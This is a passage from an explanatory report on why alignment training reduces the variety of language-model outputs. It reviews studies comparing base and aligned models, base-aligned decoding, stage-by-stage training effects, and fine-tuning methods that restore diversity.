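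The aligned model's 97 percent win rate seems to conflict with the base model's four wins out of four for originality. This may be partly because West and Potts looked only at the best poems. Suppose a judge gives every aligned story 7 out of 10, gives 97 percent of base-model stories 3, and gives the remaining 3 percent 9. The aligned model would win 97 percent of comparisons even though the base model wrote all the best stories. But a set of five base-model stories would include a 9 only about 14 percent of the time, so an effect of this size could not account for all four wins.

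The more important difference is that the Olmo judge assessed overall quality, while the poetry workers assessed originality separately. When those workers gave their overall preference, they too tended to rank the base model's poems low. Length probably matters as well, because a four-line poem can succeed on one strange image, while a story has to stay coherent. Neither result conflicts with the fall in variety, since a judge who reads two stories at a time cannot see that the model's other 15 stories have similar plots.

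The direction of the result is more certain than the exact win rate. Karouzos and colleagues warn that language models have known limitations as judges of creative work, and they present these scores as supplementary. They also ran every model at a temperature of 0.6, which may have put the base model at a disadvantage because its recommended setting is 1.0.

### Combining the two models

A developer might be able to combine the variety of a base model with the quality of an aligned one. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) first measured how the two differ on open-ended chat requests. Ten answers from the base version of Llama 3 8B fell into an average of 8.13 groups with distinct meanings, compared with 2.58 for the aligned version. A reward model scored the quality of the base version's answers at 1.28 and the aligned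 version's at 7.62.

Their method, Base-Aligned Model Collaboration (BACo), switches between the two models as it writes. In the best-performing version, the software makes each choice as follows:

1. If the aligned model's most likely next token is punctuation or formatting, the aligned model writes it.
2. Otherwise, the software checks the probability of the base model's most likely token. If that probability is below a chosen threshold, many continuations are plausible, and the base model writes the next token.
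3. If the probability is above the threshold, the aligned model writes it.

After "Once upon a", for example, the base model would give "time" nearly all the probability, so the aligned model would write the word. After "The hero of the story was a", the base model would spread the probability over many words and would probably write the next one itself. The software switches models only between whole words. A higher threshold lets the base model write more of the text and produces more variety. The base model contributes most near the beginning, where a single word can set the direction of the rest.

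BACo needs no further training, but it needs access to both models. Wang and colleagues tested it on instruction following, dialogue and creative writing, using 11 measures of diversity and two of quality. They report a 21.3 percent joint improvement in diversity and quality over the strongest competing methods that also require no retraining. They also ran each method at various settings and measured how much of the range from low to high diversity and quality it could reach. BACo scored 0.403. The next best method, in which an aligned model inserts occasional words into a base model's text, scored 0.261, and the aligned model alone scored 0.186 across a range of temperatures.

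Simply mixing the models accounts for much of this gain. On one test set, switching between them at random scored 0.451, close to the best rule's 0.474. However, random switching added variety mostly in wording, and the rule-based version did considerably better on measures of meaning. Combining two aligned models scored only 0.014, which supports the idea that the base model contributes something the aligned models lack.

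Four expert annotators also compared BACo with the aligned model, but they did not rate the base model alone. On NoveltyBench, a set of prompts designed to test variety, they judged BACo's answers more diverse for 79.0 percent of prompts and more creative for 79.6 percent. On real chat requests, the figures were 63.9 and 61.8 percent. They also rated BACo's quality higher, at 4.04 out of 5 against 2.83 on NoveltyBench, although the reward model had scored the two almost equally. The annotators agreed closely about quality but much less about diversity.

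BACo tends to end its answers too early at thresholds that strongly favor the base model. Wang and colleagues suggest detecting these short answers by their length and generating them again. They also warn that greater diversity could lead to harmful text, and recommend using BACo with standard content filters and keeping it out of high-stakes applications.

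## Where in training the narrowing arises, and whether it is a necessary cost

Comparing a base model with a finished assistant cannot show which stage of training reduced the variety, or whether the model already favored the same answers before alignment training began. The Allen Institute for AI publishes copies of its models after each stage, and researchers used them in several 2026 studies to look for the source of the narrowing.

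### A base model has many distributions

In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West gave models 15 random-choice tasks, such as rolling a die or picking a prime number under 50. They tested an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, each as a base model and again after SFT, DPO and RL. They began the model's answer with one of 100 openings, from "According to my calculations, the number is" to "Yeet! The number is literally", and collected 2,000 valid answers for each opening.

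The base models' answers depended heavily on the opening. On the digit task, for example, one opening led to a clear preference for 7 and another to a strong preference for 1. After SFT, all the openings produced nearly the same distribution. Samanta and colleagues then searched the base model's 100 distributions for the one closest to the SFT model's, and on most tasks they found a close match. They compare this to a liquid crystallizing around a seed, and conclude that SFT selects a distribution the base model already had.

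DPO and RL concentrated probability further on the same high-probability answers. The measure was how much probability each model gave to the smallest set of answers that held 90 percent of the seed distribution's probability. By the end of training, that probability was about 1.43 times the base model's average for OLMo 2 and 1.28 times for Tulu 3.

The case for a seed is weaker than the case for convergence, because picking the closest of 100 candidates after the fact will always turn up some resemblance. A distribution from OLMo 2's base model also matched Tulu 3 after SFT, and Samanta and colleagues take this as a sign that the favorites come from the task and the training text. But they chose that distribution for its resemblance too, and the Allen Institute based OLMo 2's post-training on the Tulu 3 recipe.

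The exception was random integers from 1 to 500, where SFT still drew the distributions together but the later stages did not concentrate probability on the seed's most likely answers. The measure may explain this result. With 2,000 answers spread over 500 integers, each integer gets about four on average, so chance strongly affects which integers make up the top 90 percent. The measure also treats 347 and 348 as unrelated. For random color names and one-word metaphors about time, none of the 100 openings reproduced the SFT model's distribution. The evidence that SFT selects an existing distribution therefore comes from tasks with a short list of valid answers.

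These results suggest that whether a base model is close to uniform may depend on the prompt. West and Potts measured Llama 3.1's responses to one request, and a different wording might have made it strongly favor one number. The safer claim is that a base model can give fairly even numbers after a suitable prompt, while an aligned model gives much the same uneven ones whatever the opening. This claim applies only within a chat, because all the openings were ways for an assistant to start its answer. In 2022, janus got fairly even numbers from a tuned model by imitating a Python session, so SFT may preserve other distributions that an ordinary request doesn't elicit.

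### Planting metaphors in the training data

Finished checkpoints show that SFT narrows answers, but not what in the training data causes the narrowing. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, ran SFT themselves so that they could control the examples. They trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples from the LIMA dataset, plus 30 metaphors that taught it the format "[topic] is a [image]". They then asked the model for 100 metaphors each about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. None of the 30 training metaphors covered those topics, yet the most common image for each topic made up 39 percent of answers on average. The most common image was a river for time and a photograph for nostalgia.

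Next they planted one metaphor per topic in the training data, as the answer to the exact request they later used in the test. When the planted metaphor used the model's most common image, that image rose to between 48 and 92 percent of outputs, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common image, that image reached only 1 to 12 percent. The model did not pick up food images, such as time as a sandwich, from a single example, even after 14 passes through the data. After training on the sandwich metaphor, it still called time a river in 48 percent of its answers.

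Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can reveal and amplify convergence but not introduce it. That conclusion is too strong, because in their own follow-up the model did learn the sandwich metaphor when the data contained five to seven copies of it. Seven copies are less than 1 percent of this small dataset, and a stock phrase could easily appear that often in a commercial dataset with many answers written by one assistant. They reply that even one copy is a generous test, since models converge on many answers that never appear in their alignment data. The experiment does establish that a familiar image needs much less training to become dominant than a strange one.

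They also produced the narrowing without further training. After the plain prompt "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the Llama base model used images ranging from a rubber band to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, the model called time a river 87 percent of the time. The OLMo 3 and Qwen3 base models most often called it a thief, in 85 and 76 percent of answers. Time was an extreme case. Llama's most common image for language, a bridge, appeared in only 21 percent of answers.

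Like the assistant's greeting, well-known metaphors in the prompt also triggered the narrowing. When the prompt contained three of them about other subjects, Llama called time a river or a thief in 99 percent of answers. With three less conventional metaphors, it did so in 29 percent. A base model continues a text in the style in which it began, so it follows conventional metaphors with another conventional one.

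However, the base model's most common metaphors did not always remain the most common after training. When given the assistant-style opening, the base Llama model most often called nostalgia a time machine and language a bridge, but after the small SFT run it most often called them a photograph and a map. The base model seems to have several strong associations for each topic, and the training data influences which one becomes most common. Some of these associations may come from AI-written text. Fortier and colleagues did not trace the metaphors to the pretraining data, and they planted metaphors in only one base model.

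### The same stages with different data

Fortier and colleagues also compared the meanings of 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts, using Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 at two sizes each. On a scale where 1 means identical, average similarity was between 0.71 and 0.81 after SFT and between 0.81 and 0.84 after RL. They describe the increase after SFT as modest, but in the 8-billion-parameter Tulu model DPO raised similarity from 0.71 to 0.80, cutting the difference between answers by about a third. They did not test base models, so the comparison does not show how much SFT contributed.

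Karouzos and colleagues followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from its base model along three training routes. They measured variety by how far apart the model's answers were in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. Changes are percentages of the base model's variety.

| Route | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
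| RL only | not used | not used | −7 | 93 |

Think and Instruct go through the same training stages in the same order, but SFT reduced diversity far more in Think, while DPO reduced it far more in Instruct. The training method alone therefore doesn't determine the loss. Think's SFT stage used about 2.3 million worked solutions from just two teacher models, while Instruct's used a similar number of examples from a wider range of sources. Training on the narrower data may have left Think with little diversity for DPO to remove.

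When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning first, accuracy fell on many tasks but variety did not recover, so the loss of variety was not a side effect of the written reasoning.

The two routes are not a clean experiment, because Instruct SFT started from the Think SFT model rather than the base model. Think SFT had already cut variety to 38 percent of the base model's level, and Instruct SFT on broader data raised it to 62 percent. This is good evidence that SFT does not always narrow a model, but it makes the table's 38 percent loss for Instruct SFT hard to compare with the 62 percent loss for Think SFT. Both routes also ended at nearly the same level, so the choice of data affected when variety was lost more than how much was lost.

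Which training stage reduces variety most also depends on model size. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures variety by the effective number of plausible next tokens and reports story-writing results for two sizes of OLMo 2. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced this number by 42.3 percent and DPO by 20.5 percent. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO caused the larger drop, at 25.6 percent compared with 14.9 percent for SFT.

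### Why training favors the usual answer

SFT narrows a model's output when the training examples are narrow. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a model on sets of about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. The fewer topics the training stories covered, the fewer the model's own stories covered.

Preference training adds its own pressure toward narrower output. Human annotators tend to favor text that is already likely under a base model, even when choosing between equally correct answers, according to *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025), as summarized in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026). A reward model trained on such choices will score the familiar answer higher.

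*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows that the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point can turn a majority preference into near-certainty. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often and 80 percent of people prefer one of them, which is odds of 4 to 1. With the penalty weight β at 0.1, the ideal model raises those odds to the tenth power, about a million to one.

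A model's outputs can narrow even when it can still describe the alternatives accurately. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a target distribution, such as 70 percent A and 30 percent B, and asked for one random draw per call. Over 200 calls, it always answered A. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave 70 and 30. They measured error as the share of probability that would have to move to match the target. Across five tasks, the error averaged about 0.5 for sampling and 0.03 for describing.

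The prompt stated the target, so describing it took little more than copying. A test on public-opinion surveys was harder because the model had to estimate what people think. GPT-4o's average error against the real responses was 0.46 when it was asked to answer as 100 different people and 0.22 when it was asked once for the overall distribution.

Jang and colleagues also measured the sampling failure at each stage of OLMo 2's training. The average error was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RL. When they exaggerated the changes SFT had made to the model's weights by a quarter, the error rose from 0.317 to 0.410. The prompt stayed the same, which ties the failure to the SFT update and not to the chat format.

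More training does not by itself have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 with extensive further pretraining, much of it on code, had an error of 0.168, slightly below the base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version had 0.540. But all three base models tested failed on both of the targets with uneven probabilities over five options.

### Is the loss a necessary price?

West and Potts found that better leaderboard scores went with more predictable answers, but their finding covers only four recipes applied to Llama 3.1. A strict trade-off would mean that no recipe could produce a model that is both useful and unpredictable, so one clear counterexample would refute it.

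Accuracy limits variety when a question has only one correct answer. A model that solves a math problem correctly in 93 percent of attempts has to give the same final answer in at least 93 percent of them. No similar constraint applies to requests for a random number or a poem. A model that gives consistent answers to the math problem and varied answers to the other requests would be a counterexample to the claim that narrowing is a necessary cost.

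The RL-only models of Karouzos and colleagues kept 93 percent of the base model's variety, but this may be because training had changed them so little. They solved 50 to 61 percent of grade-school math problems on a single attempt, about the same as the base model's 56 percent and well below the 93 percent for Think and 80 percent for Instruct.

The same test shows that varied answers can help even when only one answer is right. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points, to about the level of a single answer from Instruct. It raised Think's accuracy by only 0.4 points, partly because Think had little room to improve and partly because its 16 answers were nearly identical.

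Skobelev and colleagues show that ordinary SFT can bring a model's variety to a chosen level. They measure variety by dividing the probability that two independent answers from a model match by the probability that two people's answers match. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as the people. For example, if people choose among three options with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, two of them agree with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. A model that chooses with probabilities of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02 gives matching answers with probability of about 0.82, so the ratio is about 2.1.

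One study fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on answers to three large social surveys. Three of the models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, where a higher ratio means less variety. The fourth started near 1 but became less varied early in training, reaching 2.2 on one survey. After about 3,000 examples, all four had typical ratios within 10 percent of 1 on every survey. This is strong evidence against the idea that SFT must narrow a model. It is weaker evidence about the trade-off, because the main experiments measured variety and not whether the models remained good assistants. The ratio also doesn't measure which answers are popular, so a model could score 1 while favoring the wrong option.

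Springer and colleagues measured both. Their method has three steps:

1. During pretraining, short tags that describe the content, such as its topic, location and characters, precede each passage.
2. During SFT, the model sees tags before each example answer, but the training does not adjust its predictions of almost all of them. It learns how to write a good answer on a given theme without learning to prefer the themes in the SFT data.
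3. When a user makes a request, the model first writes its own tags, drawing on the variety it learned in pretraining, and then writes an answer to fit them.

At 2.5 billion parameters, this tagging method closed about 85 percent of the gap in story variety between the base model and a model trained with ordinary SFT. It averaged 62.3 percent accuracy on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, against 62.4 percent with ordinary SFT, and scored 36.4 percent on grade-school math, against 35.4. Of these results, this comes closest to a counterexample to the claim that narrowing is unavoidable. But the models are small, the study did not include DPO or RL, and the method needs tags from pretraining onward, so a developer cannot simply apply it to an existing base model. The missing stages may matter more than the need for tags, since much of an assistant's usefulness comes from DPO and RL.

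Slocum and colleagues split the penalty used in preference training into two parts, one that rewards variety and one that keeps answers likely under the starting model, so developers can raise the first without changing the second. On chat requests, their models combined variety and quality better than DPO with a raised temperature, although quality eventually fell as variety increased. On the hardest grade-school math problems, their method beat standard DPO by 10 percent when models had 128 attempts. Standard DPO remained best on easy and medium problems, and the more varied models did worse when they had only one attempt.
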